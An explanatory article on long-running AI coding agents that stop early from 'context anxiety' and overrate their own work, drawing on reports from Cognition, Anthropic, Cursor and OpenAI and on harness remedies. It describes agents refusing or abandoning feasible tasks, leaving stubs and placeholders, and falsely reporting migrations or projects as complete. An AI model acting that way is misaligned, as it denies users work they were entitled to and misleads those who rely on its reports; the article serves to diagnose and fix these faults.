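# Context Anxiety and Self-Grading in Long-Running AI Agents

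## How a long agent run works and where the two failures occur

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by using software tools, such as a file editor or a web browser, and choosing which to use next. Developers now leave agents to write code or build whole applications for hours at a time. Such a run can fail because the task is too hard for the model, but it can also fail in two ways that have less to do with skill. The agent may finish early because it believes it is running out of room for text when enough remains. This is called context anxiety, a term that describes the behaviour without implying anything about feelings. The agent may also make an error in self-grading, the assessment of its own work, by judging flawed work to be good.

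Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, used the term "context anxiety" in its post *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (29 September 2025) to describe how the model left tasks incomplete while it still had plenty of room in its context window. Anthropic, which makes the model, adopted the term in March 2026 and described a second fault, the tendency of agents to praise their own mediocre work.

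### The loop

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The model cannot open a file or run a program itself. The software around it, which developers call the harness, runs the model's tools, feeds back the results and manages the text the model sees.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a run of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model its standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request. The model can respond by calling a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. The harness then carries out the call, adds the output to the end of the text and sends the longer text back to the model. The model can instead write a message to the user, which ends the run whatever the message says.

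The model's only information about the run is the text in its input, so the harness has to supply the history again at every call. Anthropic estimates that a job such as reworking a program's login code and updating the tests can take dozens of calls, and Bolin allows for hundreds.

### How the window fills

The context window is all the text a model can refer to at once, including what it is writing, and it has a fixed maximum size, measured in tokens. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* lists the maximum as 200,000 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one million for Claude Opus 4.6 and several later models.

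Suppose that an agent with a 200,000-token window has to move a small shop's website from one payment provider to another, and that twelve files mention the old provider. With invented but plausible figures, the run might go like this:

| Step | Tokens added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, tool descriptions, the user's request | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Search for every mention of the old provider | 6,000 | 18,000 |
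| Read the twelve files | 60,000 | 78,000 |
| Edit eight of them | 24,000 | 102,000 |
| Run the tests three times along the way | 42,000 | 144,000 |
| Open the new provider's documentation | 16,000 | 160,000 |

Tool results make up 124,000 of the 160,000 tokens, and the agent's own edits only 24,000. Every file stays in the window after the agent has dealt with it, and so do two test logs that later runs have made obsolete. At the same rate, the four remaining files will take 12,000 tokens. A last test run will take 14,000, for a total of 26,000, so the job fits in the 40,000 tokens still free. A million-token window would fill the same way, but later.

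### Compaction and context reset

Harnesses usually shorten the history before the context window is full. One light measure, which Anthropic describes, is to delete old tool results but keep a record that the calls took place. In the shop example, deleting the two obsolete test logs would free 28,000 tokens. The heavier and more common measure is compaction, which replaces earlier history with a summary so that the same run can continue. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes how this works in one version of the company's service. Once the input passes a threshold, 150,000 tokens by default, the model summarizes the run so far, and the server then drops every message before the summary. In the shop example, this would happen just after the agent opened the documentation. The default prompt instructs the model to write down the state of the work, the next steps and whatever it has learned. The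 server also drops the user's original request, so the model keeps only as much of it as the summary repeats.

Products differ in what they keep alongside the summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps the five files the agent opened most recently, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. A newer form of Anthropic's compaction service, which its *Compaction overview* recommends wherever available, can keep the last few exchanges word for word. OpenAI returns an encrypted item, so a developer cannot read it to see what was left out.

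In a context reset, the harness goes further and clears the window, then starts a fresh agent from a written handoff. This document, typically a file, records how far the previous agent got and what should happen next.

| What the model sees | After compaction | After a context reset |
|---|---|---|
| Its place in the run | The middle of a run that continues | The start of a new run |
| The user's request | Whatever the summary repeats, unless the harness keeps the original | Whatever the harness or the handoff restates |
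| Earlier work | The summary, in some products with recent exchanges or files | The handoff |
| Old tool results | Gone, apart from any the harness keeps | Gone |
| Project files on disk | Unchanged, and open to rereading | Unchanged, and open to rereading |

Compaction and a reset both leave the model with a short account of work it can no longer see, but Anthropic treats the difference between them as important for context anxiety. In its account, compaction preserves continuity without giving the agent a clean slate, so the tendency to wrap up can persist, while a reset gives the agent a clean slate but depends entirely on a good enough handoff. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how a harness may also store the complete log of a run outside the context window. The model can't see any of that log until the harness retrieves part of it.

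### Two decisions, and a failure at each

At every step of the loop, the agent decides whether to continue by calling another tool or stop by writing the message that ends the run. GitHub describes its coding agent the same way. In the basic version of the loop, nothing checks that the task is complete when the agent sends that message.

The agent also has to decide whether its work is any good. Some harnesses require an explicit review at the end of each stage. Otherwise the judgement is implicit in what the agent does, such as moving on to the next file or calling the result "fully working" in the final report.

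Context anxiety can make the agent decide to stop too early. If the shop agent halts at 160,000 tokens with eight files done and says that space is running low, it has abandoned work that would have fit. The same belief can also make it cut corners before it stops, for example by putting placeholders in the last four files instead of making real edits. Self-grading can make the agent wrong about the other decision, whether its work is correct. Suppose the agent has enough room and edits all twelve files, but refunds still go to the old provider and no test covers them. It reviews its changes, judges them correct and wrongly reports that the migration succeeded.

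Either fault alone still leaves the user with something useful. An agent that stops after eight files but assesses its work accurately will report that four remain, and the user can send it back to finish. If it instead approves the unfinished work, it will report the migration as complete, and the shop may not discover the problem until a customer's payment fails.

The two decisions also influence each other. An agent that grades its work too generously has a reason to stop. An agent that thinks it is short of tokens has a reason to skip checks, each of which used 14,000 tokens in the example, more than the four remaining edits combined. Compaction or a reset can then make the mistake permanent. Once "migration complete" is in the summary or handoff, the agent continues from that claim and no longer sees the logs that might have contradicted it. These links follow from how the loop works,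 but Anthropic describes the two faults separately and doesn't report how often they occur together.

A developer can take either decision out of the agent's hands. Osmani's *Practical Loop Engineering* quotes a description of a Claude command that affects both. The user states what counts as done, and each time the agent tries to stop, a second model checks whether it has met that condition. If it hasn't, the agent goes back to work, up to a set number of attempts. When two agents divide a task this way, the one that produces the work is called the generator, and the one that tests and grades it is called the evaluator.

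### Telling them apart from similar faults

Context rot is the easiest thing to mistake for context anxiety. It is the loss of accuracy and recall as the text in the window grows, regardless of how much space the model believes is left. Willison (2025) traces the phrase to a June 2025 comment on the forum Hacker News. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) measured the effect on 18 models. In the main experiments, researchers placed a sentence in a long document and asked a question that only that sentence answered. They kept the sentence and question the same while adding irrelevant text. Performance fell as the input grew, and since the task had become no harder, length was the likely cause. Those models are now old, but Anthropic's current documentation still warns of the effect, describing it as a gradual decline rather than a sudden collapse.

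Rot depends on the text actually in the window, while anxiety depends on the model's estimate of how much room is left. One source for that estimate is a token budget, the number of tokens the harness reports as available, which can differ from the real limit. An agent with a nearly empty window could therefore show anxiety if the harness wrongly reported that little space remained, and an agent deep into a million-token window could suffer from rot without any estimate of its limit. In ordinary use the two occur together, because adding text to the window reduces the remaining room. A reset shortens the text and restores the room at the same time, so a run that recovers afterwards may have had either problem. To separate them, an experimenter has to hold the text constant and change only the stated budget.

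A run can also reach the actual limit of the context window. The text then breaks off because the window is full, not because the model chose to stop. On recent Claude models, the service returns a code showing that the window was full, so a developer can find the cause in the log. Some chat products instead drop the oldest messages as new ones arrive, and an agent running that way could lose its instructions without any such signal.

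An agent may also leave work unfinished because it lacks the skill to do it. An agent that cannot edit the four remaining files will fail even with an empty context window, so one useful check is to give those files to a fresh copy of the same model. If the copy succeeds, lack of skill was not the obstacle, although context rot may have been. If the remaining work would not have fitted in the window, the agent that stopped and said so was correct, and the label of context anxiety does not apply.

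A self-grading error can look like deliberate deception. To deceive, the agent would have to recognise the flaw and report otherwise in order to mislead. In a self-grading error, the agent misjudges its work and faithfully reports that judgment. The final message can be identical in both cases, so a false report of success does not establish intent. Evidence for either explanation has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from notes the model wrote while working.

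Sycophancy is a model's flattery of a user, such as praising a business plan because the user wrote it or clearly hopes for praise. An agent can overrate its own work even without a user to please, for example when it grades its code in an internal check that nobody will read. Self-preference is the narrower tendency of a model to rate its own output above equally good output from elsewhere. Detecting it requires comparing the model's ratings of both, because a model that gives its own work high marks may be just as generous to everyone else's.

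## Developers' reports of agents finishing early

The earliest evidence of context anxiety came from companies that build coding agents. Cognition noticed it while integrating Claude Sonnet 4.5 into Devin, and Anthropic's engineers saw it with the same model in their own harness. Other developers have since described agents that stop too soon, although most don't link this to the context window.

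### Cognition's report on Devin

Cognition rebuilt Devin instead of just swapping in Sonnet 4.5, because the model behaved differently from its predecessors. It was the first model the company had seen that kept track of its own context window. As it approached the limit, it would summarize its progress unprompted and become more decisive about fixes that would finish the task. That is reasonable when an agent is running out of room, but Sonnet 4.5 also took shortcuts and left tasks incomplete when it had plenty left.

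Agents may finish early partly because the model underestimates how many tokens it has left. Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 did this consistently, and that it gave very precise figures for these wrong estimates. In the shop migration example, the agent has 40,000 tokens free and needs 26,000 to finish. If it estimates that it has only 19,412 left, stopping is a sensible decision based on a wrong number. A developer who sees such an exact figure in the log may also take it for a measurement and not think to check it. Cognition doesn't publish any of the estimates or say whether Devin or Anthropic's service had told the model how many tokens it had left.

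Sonnet 4.5 also ran several tools at once, such as reading a batch of files. This fills the context window faster, so the agent starts to wrap up sooner. According to Cognition, the model ran more calls in parallel early in the window and grew cautious near the limit. Cognition inferred from this behaviour, as an outsider, that Anthropic had trained the model to anticipate how much text its tool calls would produce.

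The model took more notes as the limit approached. It saved summaries to files with names such as CHANGELOG.md, for the user and for its own later reference. Cognition tried relying on these notes alone to see whether they could replace part of Devin's memory system, but performance fell. The notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and an agent working from them later could not tell what was missing. In some runs the agent used more tokens on summaries than on the problem itself. It also wrote more summaries when the context window was shorter and had less room for them.

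Cognition first tried telling the model not to finish early. Reminders at the start of the prompt weren't enough, and the company had to repeat them at the end. Cognition doesn't give the wording or explain why the position mattered. It may have mattered because, late in a long run, an instruction at the top can be more than 100,000 tokens away from the latest tool output. Reminders use few tokens, but an agent firmly told to continue may also fail to save its progress when the context window is almost full.

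### The million-token workaround

Cognition then switched on a version of Sonnet 4.5 with a one-million-token window, a beta feature at the time, but capped use at 200,000 tokens. Cognition reported that with this "unexpected" trick, the model behaved normally and didn't take the shortcuts.

After using 160,000 tokens, the shop agent would now have a nominal 840,000 left instead of 40,000, with the same files and test logs in its context. The workaround is the most informative part of Cognition's report because context rot should have been just as bad with the larger window. If the shortcuts disappeared anyway, the model's estimate of its remaining room more likely caused them. The workaround still falls short of an experiment, because Cognition doesn't report how many runs it did with and without the larger window, and a beta version may differ from the standard one in more than its advertised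 maximum.

With the workaround, the model overestimates its remaining space by 800,000 tokens, the opposite of its original error. It therefore isn't prompted to save its progress as it nears the cap, and the harness must compact the history at the right moment without its help. Devin already had a system for that, but a simpler agent might not. The workaround also requires a model with a larger context window than the developer wants to use. Cognition doesn't say why it kept the cap, though longer inputs cost more to process and bring more context rot.

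Cognition published figures only for the rebuilt Devin as a whole, which was twice as fast as the old version and scored 12% better on the company's own junior developer tests. It is unknown how much of these gains came from the remedies for context anxiety.

### Context resets at Anthropic

Anthropic found that compaction alone could not get Sonnet 4.5 through long tasks, so it built its harness around context resets, which it calls essential for that model. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes the harness. An initial agent ran once, expanded the user's request into a list of features and wrote a startup script for later sessions. The harness then repeatedly started a coding agent with an empty context window. Each session worked on one feature, ran the tests, saved the code and left a progress note for the next.

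Anthropic says a reset succeeds where a summary fails because a summary doesn't give the agent a clean slate. It doesn't explain further, but the agent loop suggests how this could matter. After compaction, the model can still see that it is partway through a long run. The summary also comes from an agent that may already have been wrapping up. If the shop agent writes "eight files done, space running low, finish with a short report", the model reads that warning even though its window is now almost empty. A fresh agent reads a handoff listing four files to edit and finds no sign that the run has been long. The handoff could repeat the same warning, which is one reason to fix its format in advance.

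These mechanisms are conjecture, and other explanations fit Anthropic's report just as well. A reset shortens the text, and Anthropic says it also fixes the loss of coherence in long contexts. The harness also gave each fresh agent a single feature to build. An agent with such a small task may finish long before its context window fills, regardless of its estimate of the limit.

Anthropic acknowledges that resets make the harness more complicated, use extra tokens and slow each run down. Suppose the harness resets the shop agent at 160,000 tokens. The new agent needs the instructions and tool descriptions (12,000 tokens), the four unedited files (20,000), the new provider's documentation (16,000) and the handoff itself, say 2,000. It must read these 50,000 tokens before its first edit, whereas the old agent needed only 26,000 more to finish the job. Later calls use fewer tokens because the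 history is shorter, but a reset isn't worthwhile this close to the end. The user also has to wait while the new agent reads, and the developer has to write and maintain the code that decides when to reset, collects the handoff and starts the next session.

A reset can also lose information. Cognition had trouble with incomplete notes, and handoffs can have the same problem. Anthropic points out that it is hard to know in advance which tokens later steps will need. If the handoff for the shop omits refunds, the next agent may never look at them.

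### Opus 4.5 and the end of the resets

The resets lasted one model generation. In its March 2026 post, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behaviour on its own. The engineer who wrote the post dropped the resets and ran the agents as one continuous session, with automatic compaction to handle the growing history. Later accounts make a stronger claim. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the behaviour as "gone" and the resets as "dead weight", and Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) gives the same account. Anthropic publishes no counts that would show whether the behaviour still occurs occasionally, as "largely" allows, or has stopped entirely.

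These accounts all seem to describe the same episode, so they do little to corroborate one another. In *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic says it made the discovery by running Opus 4.5 in the harness it had built for Sonnet 4.5. A harness that clears the context window before the limit could hide context anxiety in a model prone to it, so the continuous sessions are the better test. But the harness for those sessions also had a new, separate evaluator that could fail an unfinished stage and send it back. An agent that stopped early would have had to resume, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the evaluator sent work back for that reason.

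AI Engineer's *Anthropic's Applied AI team on the Evolution of Agentic Surfaces* (2026), a write-up of a conference talk, reports that leaving the resets in place with Opus 4.5 added latency and sometimes wrongly discarded cached context. A cache lets the service reuse its earlier processing of a text, so losing it means spending time and money to process the same text again.

Anthropic draws the general lesson that each part of a harness reflects an assumption about what the model can't do, and that this assumption can become outdated when a new model arrives. The lesson is sound for anyone who maintains a harness, but it also helps Anthropic sell Managed Agents, a service in which the company maintains the harness for its customers. Two of these accounts promote that service.

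Anthropic reports that a builder agent using the next model, Opus 4.6, worked coherently on a music program for more than two hours but left some features as stubs, including a record button that captured no sound. Anthropic doesn't connect this to a shortage of tokens. Agents can evidently leave work unfinished for other reasons, which makes other developers' reports of early stopping harder to interpret.

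### Early stopping at Cursor

Staff at Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, have written several reports of agents that stop early, but only one links the behaviour to the context window. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe a model that began refusing work as its window filled, saying the task seemed too big. They call this context anxiety and say that changes to the prompt reduced it. Cognition reported a slightly different symptom, in which Devin's model rushed its work rather than refusing it. Heule and Katz don't name their model, which may have been Sonnet 4.5 again. If so, all three groups observed the behaviour in the same model.

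The other reports come from attempts to run agents for days or weeks. In January 2026, Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, described a project in which hundreds of agents built a web browser. Lin found that Opus 4.5 tended to stop earlier than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, took shortcuts when convenient and quickly handed control back. Anthropic had found context anxiety largely gone in Opus 4.5. The two findings are compatible, because Lin doesn't say how full the context window was when the model stopped. A model might stop for reasons that more room in the window wouldn't fix, such as treating a partial result as good enough or having been trained to favour checking in with the user.

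A month later, Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* described the project's start in more detail. A single Opus 4.5 agent wrote a plan for the browser, and Lin repeatedly nudged it to "keep going". It lost track of its work and often stopped to claim success when it was far from done. Lin blames the size of the task. A task that large could also have filled the context window, which may have contributed, but we can't tell from the report.

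In a later version of the system, after Lin had moved the project to OpenAI's models, an agent again claimed to be finished too early. It had to plan, assign tasks, review and merge code, and decide whether the project was finished. This time Lin attributed the problem to the agent having too many roles, and the eventual design divided them among separate agents. Lin also found that a prohibition such as "No TODOs, no partial implementations" worked better than reminding agents to finish.

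Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026) lists stopping at partial completion among the common failures of frontier models, without singling out any developer's. To address this, Cursor's product has the user approve a plan before work starts, then uses several agents that check each other.

### Complaints about OpenAI's models

Some users of OpenAI's coding models describe a pattern closer to context anxiety. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *GPT-5-Codex is hesitant and stops*, one user writes that every version of GPT-5 begins to stall once the context has filled and Cursor has summarized it once or twice, and that starting a new chat fixes the problem. A user in another thread, *GPT5 bug after several requests stops working properly*, reports the same sequence but suspects that Cursor's summaries are the cause, not the model. In a third thread, *Cursor Fails to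 work once 80% Context is passed*, the agent announces what it will do next and then stops. Cursor was choosing the model automatically in that case, so the problem can't be attributed to a particular model.

If an agent recovers in a new chat or after a reset, its earlier trouble could equally have come from context anxiety or context rot. Here, it could also have come from a bad summary. Some complaints don't fit context anxiety. For example, another user in the first thread says GPT-5-Codex stopped after writing a single paragraph, before editing any code.

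OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex in October 2025. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team found no single large fault, but confirmed that performance falls as the number of compactions in a session rises and that a growing share of sessions used compaction. The team changed the software to avoid summaries of summaries and added a warning that advises users to start a new conversation when they can. These findings lend some support to the user who blamed the summaries, although OpenAI tested its own summaries, not Cursor's. Tibo doesn't mention a model that stopped because it expected to run out of context. The team did find a nearly opposite fault, in which GPT-5-Codex, designed to be very persistent, kept retrying slow tasks with longer and longer time limits.

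Anthropic had built resets around the model, whereas OpenAI next trained the model itself for compaction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes that model as the company's first trained to work across several context windows through compaction. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes an uninterrupted run of about 25 hours by a later model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which could reread a specification, a plan and a status file during the run. This single successful demonstration shows that very long runs need not end early, but it can't show how often such runs fail.

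Users can also notice a real fault but mistake its source. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, April 2026) noted that three faults in the harness, not the models, were behind two months of complaints about Claude Code. One of these bugs cleared Claude's older reasoning at every turn, which made it seem forgetful and repetitive. A user could easily have taken this for a worse model.

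### Loops that restart the agent

A developer who can't prevent an agent from finishing early can use a restart loop, which sends the agent back to work when it writes the message that would end its run.

The best-known version is the "Ralph Wiggum" method, or Ralph loop, which Osmani says Geoffrey Huntley and Ryan Carson popularized. It can be a short script that picks the next unfinished task from a list, builds a prompt from the task and any saved notes, and calls the agent. The script then runs the tests, adds the outcome to a progress file, marks the task as done, failed or blocked, and repeats the process. Each pass starts with an empty context window, so anything later passes need must be saved to disk. This kind of Ralph loop is therefore also a series of context resets and, like other resets, depends on good notes.

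Other restart loops keep the existing session going. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* documents the Claude command that has a second model check whether the user's condition has been met. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, reports that OpenAI's version works mainly by inserting prompts at the end of a turn. Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)* describes a third loop, for the company's Hermes agent, that feeds a continuation prompt into the same session.

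Such loops make the agent continue but don't remove its reason for stopping. An agent that stopped because it thought it had little room left in its context begins the next turn with a longer history and less room, at least until the harness compacts that history. Lin in effect ran a restart loop by hand by nudging Opus 4.5, and it failed. A later version of Lin's system, in which a judge decided whether to continue and each new cycle started fresh, did much better. That system also divided the work among many agents, so the improvement can't be attributed to the fresh starts alone.

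The loop also needs a reliable way to tell when the job is done. The Ralph script runs tests, which provide an outside check on whatever they cover. In Willison's description of Codex, the agent itself evaluates whether it has met the goal. The judge in Hermes assesses the agent's last response. An agent that wrongly announces success could end the Codex or Hermes loop much as it would end an ordinary run. This may be why OpenAI's *Follow a goal* recommends the command for tasks with a verifiable stopping condition, such as a code migration.

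A loop without a limit can waste a lot of money on a task the agent will never finish. Osmani warns that an agent with no spending cap can use up a week's budget in an afternoon. Codex's loop therefore stops when it exhausts a token budget, and Hermes's stops when it runs out of turns. Claude Code also stops if the checking model judges that the condition cannot be met.

Anthropic has used a Ralph loop for scientific work. According to Osmani, whenever Opus 4.6 claimed to be finished, the loop sent it back to work with a prompt asking whether it was really done. Over a few days, the model built a cosmology program that matched the results of an established one to within one percent. Osmani mentions no attempt without the loop, so it is unclear how much the loop contributed.

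### How much weight the reports can bear

None of these developers publishes a rate of early stopping, before or after a remedy, so readers can't tell whether the behaviour was common or rare. At least one of them, Cursor, had the means to measure it. Heule and Katz describe tests in which Cursor runs two versions of its harness side by side on real usage and compares, among other things, how much of the agent's code remains in the user's project after a fixed time. They report that in one such test, using a more expensive model to write summaries made a negligible difference. They give no figures for the prompt changes meant to reduce context anxiety.

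These companies also have products to sell, but that doesn't bias all their claims in the same direction. Cognition was announcing a new Devin and had little to gain from describing a fault in its underlying model, although a difficult model makes the rebuild look more impressive. Anthropic's admission about Sonnet 4.5 goes against its commercial interest, but its claim that the next model solved the problem deserves more caution because it promotes that model. Cursor's preference for GPT-5.2 over Opus 4.5 came from a showcase project. Fortune (2026), covering the browser, reported that Cursor and OpenAI share a vision of AI that takes on entire projects.

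The evidence also covers few models. Sonnet 4.5 is the only model that developers have linked to context anxiety by name in these reports, so the reports give little reason to expect the behaviour in language models generally.

Even so, these developers saw things that a short laboratory task could miss, because they watched agents work for hours on software that someone wanted, and they could inspect the logs and try the result. Cognition and Anthropic both saw the same model wrap up too early in different harnesses, so a bug in one company's software is unlikely to explain the behavior.

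## What a model is told about the space it has left

A language model works only from the text in its input, so it has to estimate how much space it has left unless that text includes a figure. For some models, Anthropic's service adds one. Depending on the feature, the figure is either the space left in the context window or the tokens left from an amount the developer set for the whole job.

### Context awareness

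Anthropic calls a running count of the space left in the context window "context awareness". Its *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* announced the feature with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, on the same day Cognition published its report on Devin.

According to Anthropic's documentation, the model receives its total token budget when a conversation begins. The budget is one million tokens or, for models with a smaller window, 200,000. After each tool call, the model receives a message giving the tokens used, the total and the tokens remaining. In Anthropic's example, the conversation has used 35,000 of one million tokens and has 965,000 left.

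In the shop migration, the message after the agent opened the new provider's documentation would show that 40,000 tokens remained, but not that the remaining edits and tests need 26,000. The model still has to estimate that need, and if it estimates 50,000, it will stop early despite having read the correct figure for the remaining space.

Anthropic says it trained these models to persist in a task "until the very end" instead of guessing how many tokens remain. It compares a model without the count to a cooking show contestant without a clock. Cognition saw Sonnet 4.5 take shortcuts with plenty of room left even though the model had context awareness, which should have prevented this.

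It is unclear why the count didn't help. Seeing it may have made the model rush, and the training may have made the model attend to the limit without making it any better at judging whether the remaining work would fit. The messages may also never have reached the model inside Devin. Cognition found that the model consistently underestimated its remaining space, which would be odd if it had just read the exact number. The count does go out of date between tool calls, for instance while the model writes a long file, but that error would make the model overestimate its remaining space.

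Anthropic published test results for the features it announced alongside context awareness. On an internal set of search tasks, automatically deleting old tool results improved performance by 29%, and adding a memory tool, which lets the model keep notes in files outside the window, raised the gain to 39%. It published no comparison of the same model with and without the running count.

When Anthropic replaced Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.5 and found context anxiety largely gone, it may also have removed the countdown, which could explain the improvement. Anthropic's documentation describes context awareness for Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and its *Prompting best practices* adds Sonnet 5, but neither page lists an Opus model. This explanation is conjecture, since Anthropic credits the model and its lists may be incomplete. Sonnet 4.6 is also evidence against it, because that model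 receives the countdown and none of the developers' reports name it as having the problem.

### Why a larger total could have helped Devin

The stated total could explain Cognition's million-token workaround, although neither company has confirmed this. An older version of Anthropic's documentation listed the total as 200,000 tokens by default, 500,000 for enterprise users of its chat product and one million for developers in the beta. If Devin's model received these messages, switching on the beta would have changed the total stated at the start and every later count.

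A larger total would also make the model's estimation errors less important. Underestimating its remaining space by 20,000 tokens can determine whether it finishes when 40,000 remain, but hardly matters when 840,000 remain.

The workaround is evidence that some text gave the model the larger total, because a model has no other way to learn that its window has grown. This inference doesn't hold if the beta differed in some other way that mattered.

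Cognition may have kept its cap so that every request stayed at the ordinary price. According to the older documentation, requests above 200,000 tokens cost twice as much for input and one and a half times as much for output. The workaround no longer seems to be available, as Anthropic's later documentation lists only a 200,000-token window for Sonnet 4.5.

### Task budgets

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a beta feature, added in 2026, that gives the model a countdown of the tokens left in a budget rather than the space left in its context window. A developer sets the number of tokens the agent should use between receiving a request and giving its final answer, including its reasoning, tool calls, tool results and written output. The server inserts the countdown into the text, where only the model can see it. The countdown is meant to help the agent finish its work as the budget runs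 down, perhaps by summarizing its findings, instead of stopping in the middle of an action.

The budget is advisory, so the model may exceed it to finish an action when interrupting would be more disruptive than finishing. A developer who needs a firm limit has to use a separate setting, which cuts off any single response that grows too long.

Anthropic illustrates the count with an agent that checks a code repository for security problems on a budget of 100,000 tokens.

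| Call to the model | What counts against the budget | Tokens | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasoning and a command to check the project's dependencies | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | The command's output (2,800), then reasoning and a search of the code (4,000) | 6,800 | 88,200 |
| 3 | The search results (1,200), then the final report (6,000) | 7,200 | 81,000 |

The agent finishes after spending 19,000 tokens. The harness resends the whole history with each call, but the server counts each piece of text only once. By the third call, the harness has sent the agent's first message, which is 5,000 tokens long, twice, but the server has deducted those tokens from the budget only once.

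A developer can make this count inaccurate by trying to keep it up to date. Each request has an optional field for the remaining budget, meant for harnesses that compact the history themselves. Once a summary has replaced the earlier turns, the server can't calculate how much of the budget the agent has already used, so the harness has to supply the remaining amount. A harness that resends the full history should leave the field empty. Anthropic warns that if it lowers the figure anyway, the countdown drops too fast and the model wraps up too early.

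Anthropic doesn't show the arithmetic, but the likely cause is double counting. In the example, the harness would subtract the 5,000 tokens from the first call and begin the second at 95,000. The server would then subtract the same 5,000 tokens again because they are in the resent history. The countdown would be at 83,200 after the second call instead of 88,200, and at 69,200 after the third instead of 81,000. In a longer run with this error, the countdown would reach zero when the agent had used only about half its budget.

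An agent that stops at that point fits the definition of context anxiety, but the model has read its countdown correctly. The fault is in the harness, and replacing the model wouldn't fix it. A developer who sees an agent stop early should therefore check the figure it received. Lowering the figure with every call also prevents the service from reusing some of its earlier processing of the text.

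Even a correct countdown can stop an agent if the budget is far too small. Anthropic gives the example of 20,000 tokens for a coding task of several hours. The model may refuse the task, cut it down drastically or stop with a partial result, because the countdown shows too few tokens to finish. The service accepts budgets as low as 20,000 tokens, so it won't reject this one. If a model unexpectedly refuses tasks after a developer sets a budget, Anthropic advises raising the budget before investigating anything else.

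Declining can be sensible if the budget is a real limit, since a half-migrated shop may be worse than an untouched one. But the developer may have meant the figure as a rough target and been willing to pay for more, and the number alone isn't enough to determine which is the case.

Anthropic recommends choosing a budget by measuring how many tokens the agent uses on typical tasks without one, then starting at the 99th percentile. Developers who follow Anthropic's sample code can easily undercount, because it adds up only what the model writes, with only a comment about tool results, which also count. In the shop migration, the edits to all twelve files come to 36,000 tokens, while the searches, file contents, documentation and test logs come to 138,000. A budget based on the edits alone would cover about a fifth of the job.

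Task budgets work with Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. None of these appears on Anthropic's lists of models with context awareness.

### Prompts against early stopping

An accurate countdown to the end of the window can still mislead an agent whose harness uses compaction, because the run will continue after the window fills. In October 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude might "try to wrap up work" near the limit and published a sample prompt to prevent this. The prompt tells the model that the harness will compact the window automatically, so the model can keep working indefinitely. It also instructs the model to save its progress as the limit approaches, to complete the task in full, and to "not stop tasks early due to token budget concerns".

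This prompt gives the model a reason to continue. If the model were only told not to stop, the countdown would still seem to justify stopping. The explanation has to be true, because in a harness without compaction, a model that follows the prompt may work until its output is cut off. Anthropic's guide also has a prompt that encourages the model to use its whole context window but warns it not to run out with a lot of unsaved work.

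*Prompting best practices*, which now covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, gives the compaction prompt in the same words. It is less certain that the prompt suits the newest models. Anthropic lists it among techniques for all current models, but introduces it with the context-aware Sonnet and Haiku models, and advises developers to retest any technique that names a particular model before using it with another. Anthropic doesn't report measuring the prompt's effect on Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5, so developers would have to test it on those models themselves.

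Anthropic's guidance for newer models still covers early stopping, but shortage of space is only one of the causes. The guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5* distinguishes two kinds. Deep into a long session, the model can announce its next step and end its turn without taking it, or ask for permission it doesn't need. It can also suggest a new session, offer to hand the work over or trim its own work, which Anthropic calls "context-budget concern". Anthropic says the most common trigger for this second behaviour is a visible countdown of remaining context. It advises developers to hide such counts where possible and otherwise to reassure the model that it has ample context left.

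For the next version, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* offers a long prompt to keep the model from ending its turn too soon. The prompt includes the sentence "Do not stop because the context or session is long," but Anthropic attributes much of the effect to the opening sentence, which establishes that the user isn't watching. That suggests the model often stops because it expects a person to answer, and a larger context window wouldn't change that. The prompt can also make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests, so an agent may continue with the wrong interpretation.

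OpenAI similarly advises developers using GPT-5.5 to define success criteria and stopping rules, especially for long-running work. An agent told to continue until all twelve files use the new provider and the tests pass can judge whether it is done without relying on how full its context window is. It can still run out of room before it finishes, so it may still need compaction or a handoff.

Both companies also warn that prompts written for older models can stop being useful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises against carrying over every instruction from earlier models, because the extra detail can add noise or make answers mechanical. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding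 tests. Anthropic doesn't say whether the deleted text included anything about context limits, so the result doesn't justify removing a prompt against early stopping without testing the change.

In the same article, Anthropic writes that earlier Claude models sometimes needed repeated instructions, or were more likely to follow instructions at the end of the context window than at the start. This may explain why Cognition had to repeat its reminders at the end of the prompt. Developers who keep a reminder for an older model may therefore need to consider its position as well as its wording.

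### Pacing and persistence

Anthropic recommends hiding countdowns from Fable 5, but its task budgets work by showing the model one. The advice and the feature are compatible if a countdown is useful only when it shows a limit the agent should respect.

Suppose the shop agent has finished its edits and has 10,000 tokens left, but the last test run needs 14,000. If the harness has no compaction, a model that is told how much space is left can save its work and report that it hasn't run the final tests. If it isn't told, it may start the tests and fill the window with their log, leaving no room for a report. If the harness does compact the history, the agent has no reason to stop at 10,000 tokens, and skipping the tests could leave the refund fault in place.

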